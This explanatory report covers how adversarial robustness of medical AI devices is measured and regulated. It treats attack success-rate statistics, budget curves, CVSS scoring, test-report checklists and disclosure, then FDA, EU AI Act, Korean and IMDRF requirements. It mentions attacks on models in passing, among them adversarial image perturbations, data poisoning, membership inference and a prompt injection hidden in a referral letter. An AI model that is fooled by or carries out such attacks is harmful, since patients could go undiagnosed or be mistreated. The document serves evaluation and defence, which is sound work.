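Testers usually try several attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends combining the results scan by scan, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a particular scan. Suppose one attack hides 40 of the 190 scans and another hides 35, with 15 scans in both groups. Together they hide 60, so reporting only the better attack's 40 would make the device look safer than it is.

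### How precise the 31.6% is

Another 190 scans would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how much of this variation to expect from chance. The Wilson method calculates it from the observed rate p, the number of cases n and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 60/190 and n = 190, the interval is about 25% to 39%, assuming the scans are independent. If they came from only 95 people, with two scans each, the true uncertainty would be greater.

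Confidence intervals help prevent false rankings. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compares attacks on commercial models that read images, using 100 attempts per model. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, one version of its new attack succeeded 70% of the time (60% to 78%) and an older attack 20% (13% to 29%), so the new one is clearly stronger. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were 85% and 84%, and the paper advises caution about such a small difference. When two attacks use the same images, testers can compare them more precisely by counting the images on which only one succeeds.

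The interval of 25% to 39% accounts only for chance in which scans the testers used. A better attack, a different hospital or a mistake in the test software could put the true rate well outside that range.

### When every attempt fails

An attack that fails on all 100 scans that testers try could still have a true success rate of about 3%. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% at p = 0.0295, which is taken as the upper limit on the true rate. With 35 failures in a row, the upper limit would be about 8%, and testers need 299 to bring it below 1%.

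*Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) applies this kind of calculation to attacks on computer processors, including cases where every sampled attack fails. The calculation works because the researchers repeat the same attack under fixed conditions, so each attempt has the same chance of success.

That assumption fails when a tester adapts the attack between attempts. Someone searching for an image change that hides a tumour might learn from each of the first 100 queries and succeed on the 101st. The first 100 failures can't be used to put an upper limit on the success rate of later attempts, because those attempts use a different attack. The 3% figure applies only to the attack as the testers ran it, on scans like the ones they used.

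*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar distinction between recorded attacks and attackers who adapt. In one analysis, the researchers changed the program that assesses an AI system and ran it on a fixed set of recorded attacks. They point out that this doesn't test an attacker who redesigns the attack for the changed program.

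Running more random tests is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Testers should therefore report the confidence limit for a fixed attack separately from how hard they tried to improve the attack.

### Results at every budget

The 60 hidden scans also depend on how much the testers allowed each pixel to change. To avoid choosing one limit, testers can find the smallest change that hides the disease in each scan, then calculate sensitivity at any budget ε:

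sensitivity at ε = scans whose smallest successful change is larger than ε ÷ all diseased scans

Scans that the device misses without an attack have a smallest change of zero. In this invented comparison, device A is the one from the example, which the testers attacked with a budget of 2/255:

| Largest change per pixel | Device A's sensitivity | Device B's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 95% | 90% |
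| 1/255 | 86% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 65% | 62% |
| 4/255 | 24% | 45% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 20% |

Device A would look better if a report gave only the 2/255 result, and device B would look better if it gave only the 4/255 result. Rankings of real models also change with the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared models that process everyday photographs and were trained to resist attack. Changing the budget from the one used in a standard ranking moved 17 models for one set of photographs by at least five places, and all ten models for another set by at least two.

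Scionis and colleagues also propose a single score, based on how far each model falls below the best model in the comparison at every budget. This avoids having to choose one budget, but adding a better model can change the other models' scores. The score also gives weight to changes that a radiologist would notice, so it is of little use to a hospital. The full curve, with the realistic range of budgets marked, is more informative.

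### How much effort the attack took

Dong and colleagues recommend a second curve, which shows accuracy against the number of queries or search steps. Two models may both eventually fall to 0% accuracy, but one that reaches it after 100 steps resists the attack better than one that reaches it after ten.

Suppose the attack on device A hides five scans after 100 queries per scan, 25 after 1,000 and 60 after 10,000. If a clinic's system accepts 200 scans a day from one user, 10,000 queries for one scan would take 50 days. A limit on repeated submissions could stop most of the attack, but not if the attacker had a private copy of the software.

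Readers also need to know what each paper counts as a query. Scionis and colleagues count every run of the model and every gradient calculation. An outsider who can only submit scans can't calculate the gradient, so 4,000 queries by the paper's count are not equivalent to 4,000 submissions to a device. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds such inconsistencies throughout this research. Some papers report success at a fixed budget, while others report the median size of the change to the input. They also often use different models and unequal amounts of computing.

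### Worst groups and worst injuries

Suppose 160 of the 200 people with the disease belong to a majority group and 40 to a minority group:

| Group | Detected before | Hidden by the attack | Success rate | Sensitivity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (160) | 153 | 40 | 26% | 71% |
| Minority (40) | 37 | 20 | 54% | 43% |
| Everyone (200) | 190 | 60 | 32% | 65% |

The attack works about twice as often on the minority group, which the overall rate does not show. The interval for that group is wide, from 38% to 69%, because there were only 37 scans to attack. Searching through many small groups for the worst one can also mislead. If testers divided the 190 scans into ten equal groups, all with a true success rate of 31.6%, the attack would typically succeed on nine of the 19 scans in the worst group, or 47%, by chance alone. A bad result in a group the testers had not chosen beforehand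 therefore needs a second test on new patients.

Success rates also count all mistakes equally. Suppose a delay of a few hours could be fatal for 15 of the 60 people with hidden disease, while the other 45 could safely wait until their next appointment. If clinicians give the urgent cases a weight of ten and the others a weight of one, the harm score is 15 × 10 + 45 × 1 = 195. A second attack that hides disease in 80 scans, none of them urgent, succeeds more often but is less dangerous, with a score of 80. Clinicians should set the weights before they see the results, and the report should also give the unweighted counts, because other clinicians may reasonably choose different weights.

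Combining different kinds of test into one score is harder to justify. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) uses a "Security Posture Score" that combines calibration with resistance to three attacks: FGSM, a one-step attack on a model's inputs; membership inference; and a black-box search for inputs that change the answer. Eniolade acknowledges that nobody has independently validated the weights. Good calibration could raise the score of a model that leaks patient records, even though calibration doesn't protect privacy. The score's only gradient-based attack is FGSM, which Carlini and colleagues say should never be the only attack in an evaluation.

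### Why a success rate is not a risk

A success rate of 31.6% doesn't mean that patients have a 31.6% chance of harm. It is one of several probabilities in the calculation:

chance of a missed disease from an attack = chance someone tries × chance they reach the scan × chance the attack works × chance nobody notices

If someone targets one patient in 10,000, reaches the scan one time in ten, fools the device 31.6% of the time and goes unnoticed half the time, the chance that a given patient is affected is 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.316 × 0.5, or about 1.6 in a million. Without any attack, the device misses 50,000 in a million. Only the 31.6% comes from a test, and the other numbers are guesses. For a patient whom someone already wants to harm, the chance of being targeted could be close to one.

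Hospitals have methods for working with such guesses. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, borrow one from radiotherapy that ranks each possible failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs (O), how severe it is (S) and how hard it is to detect (D):

risk priority number = O × S × D

In one example, an AI program helps doctors find tumours on scans, and the hospital knows nothing about its robustness. An unstable model scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, which multiply to 240. An unsuitable input scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, because staff would probably notice the strange output. If a second doctor read every scan without seeing the program's marks, the unstable model's detection score might fall from 10 to 4, reducing its total to 96.

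The occurrence rank of 3 assumes that no malicious attack will happen, so a hospital worried about one would have to choose a higher rank. The scores help set priorities, but they come from multiplying ranks, so a score of 240 doesn't mean eight times as much danger as a score of 30. Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to share their threat models and robustness tests with users, who otherwise have to assume the worst.

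### The medical rubric for CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. Its designers had office computers in mind, so its standard instructions don't cover what a flaw could do to a patient. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Christey Coley and Chase, 2019), which MITRE wrote for the FDA, provides a set of questions that adapts CVSS version 3.0 to medical devices.

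An analyst first answers questions about how an attacker could reach the flaw. Then, for each type of data or function, the analyst rates how badly someone could expose it, change it or make it unavailable. The types include patient records, diagnosis and monitoring, treatment, and clinical workflow. The worst answer for exposure sets the flaw's confidentiality rating, and the worst answers for change and unavailability set its integrity and availability ratings. If the analyst doesn't know an answer, the rubric uses the one that gives the highest score. The rubric also flags some answers for possible harm to patients, in which case the manufacturer should consider a separate safety analysis.

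If anyone on the hospital network can alter scans in the archive without logging in, but can't read or delete them, the flaw's CVSS score is 7.5. The integrity rating is high because the change affects a diagnosis. CVSS doesn't include the attack's success rate. At most, an analyst could argue that an unreliable attack is "complex", which would reduce the score to 5.9. The rubric also rates integrity "high" for a flaw that lets someone change an insulin dose, although an overdose could kill within hours. The number of patients affected doesn't change the score either, which Christey Coley and Chase list as a gap.

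The FDA qualified the rubric as a tool for assessing flaws in devices already on sale. Its *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* describes trials with four manufacturers and 14 real or theoretical flaws. Manufacturers rescored six known flaws with the rubric. Three stayed in the same severity category, two moved down and one moved up. Participants thought the new scores were more accurate, but nobody checked them against injuries.

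The FDA says analysts should always publish the "vector", a short code for the individual ratings, together with the score. Readers can then spot inconsistencies, such as those in the FDA's own summary, which twice prints identical vectors with different scores (9.9 and 10, then 7.5 and 8.3), presumably by mistake.

Experts often disagree about ratings even without such mistakes. When two US government teams scored the same medical device flaws with ordinary CVSS, only about 37% of their vectors were identical. On average, the teams agreed on each of the vector's eight parts 79.5% of the time. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ICS-CERT as of 07/07/2026* (2026) gives 79.4% for the same two teams, but it covers all kinds of industrial products and uses a newer version of CVSS. In the FDA's trials, pairs of teams that used the rubric agreed on the severity category of all three flaws. This is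 encouraging, but three flaws are too few to show that the rubric prevents disagreement.

### What a test report must contain

| Item | What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Device and model version | Software release, model hash, thresholds and hardware | The result may not apply to the version on sale |
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows and can reach | Readers can't judge whether the attack is realistic |
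| Access given | Model parameters, output scores or final answers only | Readers may compare white-box and black-box results |
| Attack settings and effort | Methods, budgets, steps, queries and days of work | A weak attack makes the device look safe |
| Data source | Hospitals, scanners, dates and any overlap with training data | The scans may be unusually easy |
| Clean baseline | Sensitivity and specificity on the unaltered scans | The attack gets the blame for ordinary mistakes |
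| Failures | Failed attacks, crashes, refusals and excluded scans | Testers can drop inconvenient results |
| Repeat tests | Number of runs, and results after any fix | One lucky or unlucky run decides the result |
| Tester independence | Who chose the attacks, who paid and who could block publication | Readers can't see a conflict of interest |
| Residual risk | Known weaknesses that remain, and who accepted them | Passing the test looks like proof of safety |

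Crashes can change a result considerably. If the test software crashed on 20 of the 190 scans and the attack succeeded on 60 of the other 170, the success rate is 35.3% of completed attempts. The rate for all 190 could be anywhere from 31.6%, if the attack would have failed on all 20 crashed scans, to 42.1%, if it would have succeeded on all of them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* is a strict example of how to report such problems. It registered two predictions before the main test and reported that both had missed, one of them only because a failed run left 39 results instead of the planned 40.

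Repeating an attack on the same scans shows how much its random choices affect the result, but doesn't make the sample of patients larger. If a real attacker could try five times, testers should also report the number of scans on which at least one of five attempts succeeds.

A second tester should be able to follow the report and get the same result. Eniolade gave three AI models a written test specification, a research model and patient data, then checked their answers against reference scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 runs, for a total of $12 and $8 respectively, while the older GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18. This suggests that a detailed specification can make repeat tests cheap. But the models followed set instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could invent an attack for an unfamiliar defence.

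Independence matters most for that creative work. Carlini and colleagues warn that developers who have spent months on a defence can easily believe in it when the first attacks fail, and advise them to switch to trying as hard as possible to break it. An outside team doesn't have to make that switch, though the hope of another contract from the manufacturer may bias it. The strongest arrangement is probably for outsiders to choose some of the attacks and have the right to publish the results after the manufacturer has had time to fix any flaws.

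Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could meet every item on their checklist. A complete report lets readers find mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the testers tried the right attack.

### What published studies leave out

Many medical AI studies don't report robustness results. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* looked for changes in performance caused by noise, lower resolution or data from a new setting. None of its 213 studies reported a figure that could be extracted, although some may have made informal checks. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of attacks on industrial systems, found that perturbation budgets were missing or inconsistently defined, and concluded that combining the results would give a precise but meaningless number.

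Clinical reporting guidelines help with reporting the data source and clean baseline, but they were not designed for recording an attacker's access or effort. As *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* explains, STARD 2015 covers diagnostic accuracy, including how researchers define the tests and which patients receive them. TRIPOD+AI covers how developers build and validate a prediction model, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge the risk of bias. STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds AI items to the STARD checklist. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* warns that the extra length may discourage people from using it.

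CLAIM, a reporting checklist for medical imaging studies, includes robustness analysis, but studies can score well on it with almost no evidence of robustness. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reviewed programs that look for disease around dental implants. The studies it covered had an average CLAIM score of 73%, even though few reported robustness and none tested the program on outside data.

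The closest match to a security report comes from outside medicine. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* checked whether each study reported its threat model, data, attack limits, the attacker's knowledge of the detector and any adaptive test. The reviewers treated a result only as a baseline if the attacker had not adapted to the detector. A medical report could use a clinical guideline for the ordinary accuracy test and add a similar list for the attacks.

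### When developers tune to the test

Developers can improve their score on a public test without making the device safer. Suppose they try 20 versions of a model on the same 200 scans. Every version has a true sensitivity of 65% under attack, and each makes its mistakes on a different random set of scans. The best version will typically score about 71% by luck, and publishing only that score will make it look as if the developers have made progress. Training on the attacks used in the test can also inflate the score.

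The usual remedy is to keep some scans and attacks hidden, limit how often developers can submit a model, and replace the hidden material regularly. Developers can still use the public set to find faults. *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology* recommends that studies using hidden labels describe the rules of the test explicitly, since readers can't inspect the labels. The organisation that holds the hidden set also needs someone to check the set for errors. Scionis and colleagues used a similar safeguard for attacks, evaluating their chosen combinations on 13 models they had held back.

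### What to publish and what to hold back

Complete reports help other researchers find mistakes, but they can also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues argue strongly for releasing code and models. In an earlier analysis of published defences, researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. But a manufacturer may not want to publish its model, and publishing altered scans that fool a device still in use could endanger patients.

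Coordinated disclosure reduces this risk. The testers report flaws to the manufacturer first and agree on a publication date that allows time for a fix. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure for Medical Devices* (Chen, 2026) describes how manufacturers can set up a team to receive these reports, score the flaws and notify customers. The public report can then give the affected versions, the access an attacker needs, the counts and the protective measures, while approved reviewers get the code and altered scans. The testers can also publish a hash of the restricted files so later reviewers can confirm that nobody has changed them.

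Secrecy should only be used to delay attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers know how a defence works, except for small, replaceable secrets such as encryption keys. If publishing an attack method would make a device unsafe, the manufacturer needs to change the device.

### When the tested model isn't the device

Eniolade tested models trained on a public breast cancer dataset and on intensive care records. The scores describe those models, not any product that detects breast cancer. Elnawawy and colleagues surveyed authorised products but didn't attack them, so their survey doesn't give a success rate for any product either.

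Reports should state in the title or summary whether the testers attacked a research model, a copy of the manufacturer's model, or the complete device. Testing a copy of the manufacturer's model gives better evidence than testing a similar research model, but it still leaves out the device's preprocessing, input checks and warnings. In the example, the 31.6% figure applies to a marketed device only if the testers sent all 200 altered scans through the version on sale and counted what appeared on the clinician's screen.

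## What regulators and standards ask manufacturers to show

As of early December 2026, the main medical device rules in the United States, the European Union and South Korea call for security tests of the whole product, but they don't specify which attacks manufacturers should run on an AI model or how well the model has to withstand them. Regulators increasingly ask what the manufacturer has done about such attacks.

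Whether a manufacturer must provide a test result depends on whether it is mentioned in a law, guidance or a standard. Laws are binding. Guidance describes the evidence a regulator expects, but a manufacturer can in principle satisfy the law in another way. Standards are voluntary unless a law makes them compulsory. Jung and Son (2026), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, compared ten laws and guidance documents from the three jurisdictions, using the versions available on 7 March 2026. They found that guidance is formally nonbinding in all three, but that in practice manufacturers must follow it to get a product authorised.

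### Section 524B and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates, and list the software components. The section doesn't mention AI or penetration tests, so a manufacturer could comply with its wording without testing the model on altered images.

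The FDA's guidance is more specific about tests. The current version dates from 3 February 2026 and, according to the FDA, replaces one issued on 27 June 2025. Since 2023, the guidance has described four kinds of security test. For an insulin-dosing app, they might look like this:

| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Whether each planned control works | The app rejects a reading without a valid code |
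| Threat mitigation | Whether the controls stop the attacks in the threat model | Testers resend an old high reading |
| Vulnerability | Whether the software has known or unknown flaws | Testers send malformed Bluetooth messages |
| Penetration | What a skilled attacker could reach | Testers try to change the maximum dose |

The guidance applies to medical software in general, so it does not require any of these tests to search for inputs that fool a model. A threat mitigation test would include such a search only if the manufacturer had listed that attack in its threat model. The most important decision for an AI device is therefore which threats the manufacturer lists before testing begins.

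For AI-enabled devices, HLC advises companies to submit threat models that cover AI, results from fuzzing and penetration tests, and a description of the controls against data leakage. Its advice refers to the 2025 version of the guidance.

### An AI draft that is still not final

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names seven AI risks, which would make it harder for manufacturers to leave the AI model out of their security analysis. Jung and Son explain that manufacturers would include these risks in a threat model for their device, then use it to choose controls, tests and the signs to monitor after release.

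HLC lists the protective measures that the FDA recommends, including adversarial training, checks on the source of training data, and differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals less about any one patient. But using a measure doesn't prove that it works, so a reviewer would also need test results. In the skin-lesion study by Neethunath and colleagues, one network with adversarial training still fell to 0.2% accuracy under the strongest attack.

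The draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends on 30 September 2027. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI by then. These are goals rather than deadlines, and one of the seven final documents on the priority list was carried over from the year before.

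HLC reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, on topics such as data poisoning, control of data and access to personal information. Some questions concern products for which the FDA had never before asked for security documents, including offline products with only a USB port.

The FDA's broad reading of section 524B may explain some of these questions. Its June 2025 guidance counted USB ports and other hardware connectors among the features that can enable a device to connect to the internet. There is also a practical reason to ask, because a technician's infected laptop could replace a model file through a USB port. HLC doesn't say how many questions its lawyers have seen, and a law firm knows mainly about its own clients' applications. Even so, a manufacturer preparing an application now would be unwise to ignore the draft just because it isn't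 final.

### CR515 and what FDA recognition means

The closest thing to a standard on this subject is *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515), published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US organisation that writes standards for medical equipment. CR515 covers threats specific to machine learning, from data collection to maintenance, and leaves general device security to other documents.

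HLC describes 15 types of threat, including poisoning, adversarial inputs, membership inference and attacks on third-party machine-learning libraries. It also covers attacks that change a prediction after the model has made it, which a test of the model alone would miss.

In March 2026, AAMI (2026) announced that the FDA had added CR515 to its database of recognised consensus standards. Manufacturers can now declare in their applications that they conform to CR515, and this declaration can replace some of the detailed evidence they would otherwise submit. Conforming is still voluntary, and recognition doesn't mean that the FDA has approved any product that follows CR515.

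A declaration of conformity is most informative when the standard contains measurable limits. For example, a laboratory can measure how much current leaks from a heart monitor and compare it with the permitted maximum. CR515 is a consensus report, a shorter format that AAMI uses to publish practical guidance quickly. As HLC describes it, a manufacturer could consider all 15 threats, declare conformity and still have a model that fails under a simple attack. Recognition still helps reviewers and manufacturers work from the same list of threats.

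### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA announced a discussion paper on devices that can't be tested on every possible input (FDA, 2026). The paper sets no expectations for current applications, according to National Law Review (2026).

According to Mondaq, the FDA is considering two scales for judging a device's risk. One runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. A program that gives a doctor a risk score for a minor condition would be low on both scales, while one that changed an insulin dose by itself would be high on both.

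The proposed two-stage evaluation begins with benchmarking and ends with clinical confirmation. The second stage could use "shadow deployment", in which the device processes real patients' data but doesn't influence their care. Other options include having the device talk with actors trained to play patients and having clinicians judge its answers.

Clinical confirmation is a poor way to test for deliberate attacks. A hospital could run a device in shadow mode for six months without anyone trying to deceive it, and the results would not show whether it resists prompt injection. Testers would have to add attacks themselves, probably during benchmarking, the first stage. Mondaq's summary lists "safety behaviour" among the subjects of that stage, but neither it nor National Law Review's summary describes a common set of attacks.

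The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, commented on 19 October 2026, the day comments closed. It supported the two scales but objected that the paper gives no consistent way to place a device on them. One manufacturer might call an output information while another calls a similar output an instruction. The Chamber asked for objective criteria with worked examples, and for requirements that rise gradually so that companies don't design products to stay just below a boundary.

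The Chamber also opposed testing for general "competency", the FDA's term for an approach modelled on how doctors train and qualify. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. It also wants the FDA to develop the evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies, which would give the Chamber's own members more say over the tests they have to pass. Even so, testing specific tasks is a good idea, because a high average score for medical knowledge wouldn't show whether a device follows an instruction hidden in a referral letter.

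Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### Europe's device rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood, are binding law. Annex I of each lists the safety and performance requirements. Section 17.2 of the MDR's Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of information security, verification and validation. For most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body (an organisation designated by a member state) checks the evidence before the product goes on sale.

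The "state of the art" requirement can become stricter as attacks improve, without a change in the law. But the manufacturer and the notified body have to decide whether, for instance, a test with FGSM alone is still acceptable in 2026, and two notified bodies could reach different answers about the same test.

MDCG 2019-16 is the main guidance on these requirements. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states' authorities, issued it in December 2019 and revised it in 2020. The guidance lists security feature tests, fuzzing, vulnerability scans and penetration tests as methods manufacturers can use.

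Jung and Son identify a problem with how this guidance, like similar guidance elsewhere, fits into ordinary safety work. Manufacturers usually assess risks with ISO 14971, an international standard that combines the probability of harm with its severity, so they may give low priority to a threat that seems unlikely to injure a patient. For example, discovering which patients' records were in a training set is a serious breach of privacy, but it doesn't change anyone's treatment. EU data protection law covers such a breach, but Jung and Son found that manufacturers have no ready way to bring that law's requirements into the device's quality system.

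### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act directly addresses attacks on models. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the developer tested the system. Hospitals could then compare the stated levels, although developers could still choose different attacks and set different limits on the attacker in their tests.

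Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that an AI medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess that device.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to AI-enabled medical devices. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The requirements will now apply to these devices from 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the same date as the deadline for having the supporting standards ready.

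### Why Article 15 may never apply directly

Article 15 could stop applying directly to medical devices before that date. Annex I of the Act divides regulated products into two groups. Products in Section A, which now includes medical devices, must meet the high-risk requirements in full as well as their own product rules. For products in Section B, those product rules come first and only limited parts of the Act apply directly.

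In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to move all the products in Section A to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) describes. The Council, which represents member states' governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*. In May, the two institutions agreed to leave medical devices fully within the Act.

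The European Commission reopened the question in December 2025, when it proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a separate reform of the device regulations. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate AI requirements and have the Commission write rules for medical AI through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. The full Parliament was due to vote at its 14–17 December session, and negotiations with the Council would follow. The 2028 date stands until the institutions agree on a change.

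The industry association MedTech Europe argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the same AI requirements could go into the device regulations, where assessors would examine them in their clinical context. It accepts that a period in which neither set of rules clearly applies is a legitimate concern.

Opponents worry most about that period. When Parliament was considering the earlier change, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful obligations that come with it, because nobody could guarantee the timing or content of the later rules. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* adds that the Commission would have to reintroduce protections that the Act already contains. TÜV-Verband represents testing companies, which have a commercial interest in more testing, while MedTech Europe's members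 have a commercial interest in less duplication.

The opponents are right about timing. If the move took effect before the new rules were ready, manufacturers would still have to follow the state of the art, but they would have no explicit duty to deal with adversarial inputs and poisoned data. The simplest protection would be to let the move take effect only once replacement rules are in force.

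Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is currently at least class IIa and needs a notified body's certificate. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that the proposed reform would also put some software for non-serious situations in class I, where manufacturers declare conformity themselves. Such software would fail the second condition Legal 500 describes, so it would presumably not be high-risk even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

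### Korea's checklist and reporting duty

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety is more prescriptive. Its cybersecurity guideline (dated November 2024 in one of Jung and Son's tables and 2025 in another) gives applicants a checklist of minimum requirements for areas such as authentication, data confidentiality and system integrity. A manufacturer that omits a requirement has to explain, with documents, why it doesn't apply.

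The checklist is vague about the AI model itself. It introduces the idea of "AI security", under which manufacturers add or select requirements to suit their device, but Jung and Son found no list of AI-specific requirements. Korea also published a guideline for generative AI devices in January 2025, while similar documents in the United States and EU were still in development. The guideline recommends that manufacturers identify threats unique to generative AI, but the hazards that Jung and Son quote from it, such as hallucination, biased data and overconfident users, can all arise without an attacker.

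Korea is stricter after a device goes on sale. Rules from April 2025 require manufacturers to report "electronic intrusion" to the ministry, healthcare providers and users. The definition includes hacking, viruses and denial-of-service attacks that affect a device's safety, efficacy or performance.

The United States and EU have no equivalent duty for individual devices. Their regulators hear about an attack mainly when it causes or could have caused injury. If someone altered scans at a clinic and a radiologist noticed in time, the event might have to be reported in the EU, where a "serious incident" includes one that might have led to death or serious harm. Copying a model through repeated queries probably wouldn't have to be reported if no patient was harmed. Jung and Son conclude that device regulators mainly see reports of harm, while cybersecurity agencies collect information about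 vulnerabilities and breaches. This split makes it harder to connect a known weakness with a pattern of strange diagnoses.

### The international draft N93

Regulators from these and other jurisdictions work together in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93), dated 7 April 2026, states in its introduction that it is neither regulation nor guidance, so manufacturers aren't required to follow it.

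N93 recommends keeping track of data sources and controlling the companies that supply and label data. For a model that keeps learning, it advises manufacturers to check who handles new data before it reaches the device, and to verify each update before using it. It also suggests grouping updates into batches, because frequent updates give an attacker more opportunities.

According to the draft, a manufacturer may mistake data poisoning for natural drift, or not notice it because the model still meets its specification. Suppose a specification requires at least 85% sensitivity and poisoning lowers a model's sensitivity from 92% to 87%. The model would still pass, but it would miss 50 more cases per 1,000 sick patients. Manufacturers therefore need to investigate unexplained drops in performance as well as check that the device stays above the required minimum.

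N93 considers it essential to specify acceptance criteria and thresholds during planning, but it leaves manufacturers to choose them.

### Who sets the pass mark

The other documents leave the same choice open:

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks about a model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | US law since March 2023 | Nothing specific to models |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, 3 February 2026; nonbinding | Tests of the threats the manufacturer lists |
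| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025 | A threat model that includes AI risks |
| AAMI CR515 | Voluntary; recognised by the FDA by March 2026 | Consideration of 15 types of threat |
| EU device regulations | Law | Security in line with the state of the art |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; due to apply to devices on 2 August 2028 | An "appropriate" level of robustness |
| Korean guidelines | Nonbinding, but expected in practice | "AI security" requirements the manufacturer selects |
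| IMDRF N93 | Draft, 7 April 2026 | Thresholds the manufacturer sets |

None of these entries contains a minimum accuracy under attack, a perturbation budget or a common attack suite. But Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness, so European standards could eventually supply some of these.

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that manufacturers that choose their own tests can choose ones they will pass. The compressed malaria model that Hasan and colleagues studied would have passed a test with FGSM as the only attack and a pass mark of 60%, even though it got every image wrong under PGD. A required set of attacks would have exposed this weakness and let reviewers and hospitals compare similar products.

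The FDA already sets numerical limits for ordinary accuracy in at least one type of device, continuous glucose monitors that send readings to other devices. For readings below 70 mg/dL, a federal regulation requires the manufacturer to show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of the true value. The rule has separate limits for higher readings. So regulators can set numerical thresholds when they can agree on a measurement and know which errors are dangerous.

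Tests against attacks are harder to standardise. A limit of 2/255 per pixel doesn't apply to a chatbot or an insulin app. Even for images, a small change in the rule can change which device passes. In the earlier invented comparison, only device A would pass a rule that required 64% sensitivity at 2/255, and only device B would pass one that required 40% at 4/255. Neither rule would measure which device was safer against someone who swaps whole files.

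Fixed tests also become outdated, and a rule that takes five years to revise could leave manufacturers defending against old attacks while new ones succeed. The consequences of failure differ between devices. A second radiologist may catch a missed tumour, but a wrong insulin dose can reach the patient within minutes. Device-specific criteria can account for these differences, as the Chamber's proposal for task-specific evaluation would, but only if someone other than the manufacturer can challenge the choice of criteria.

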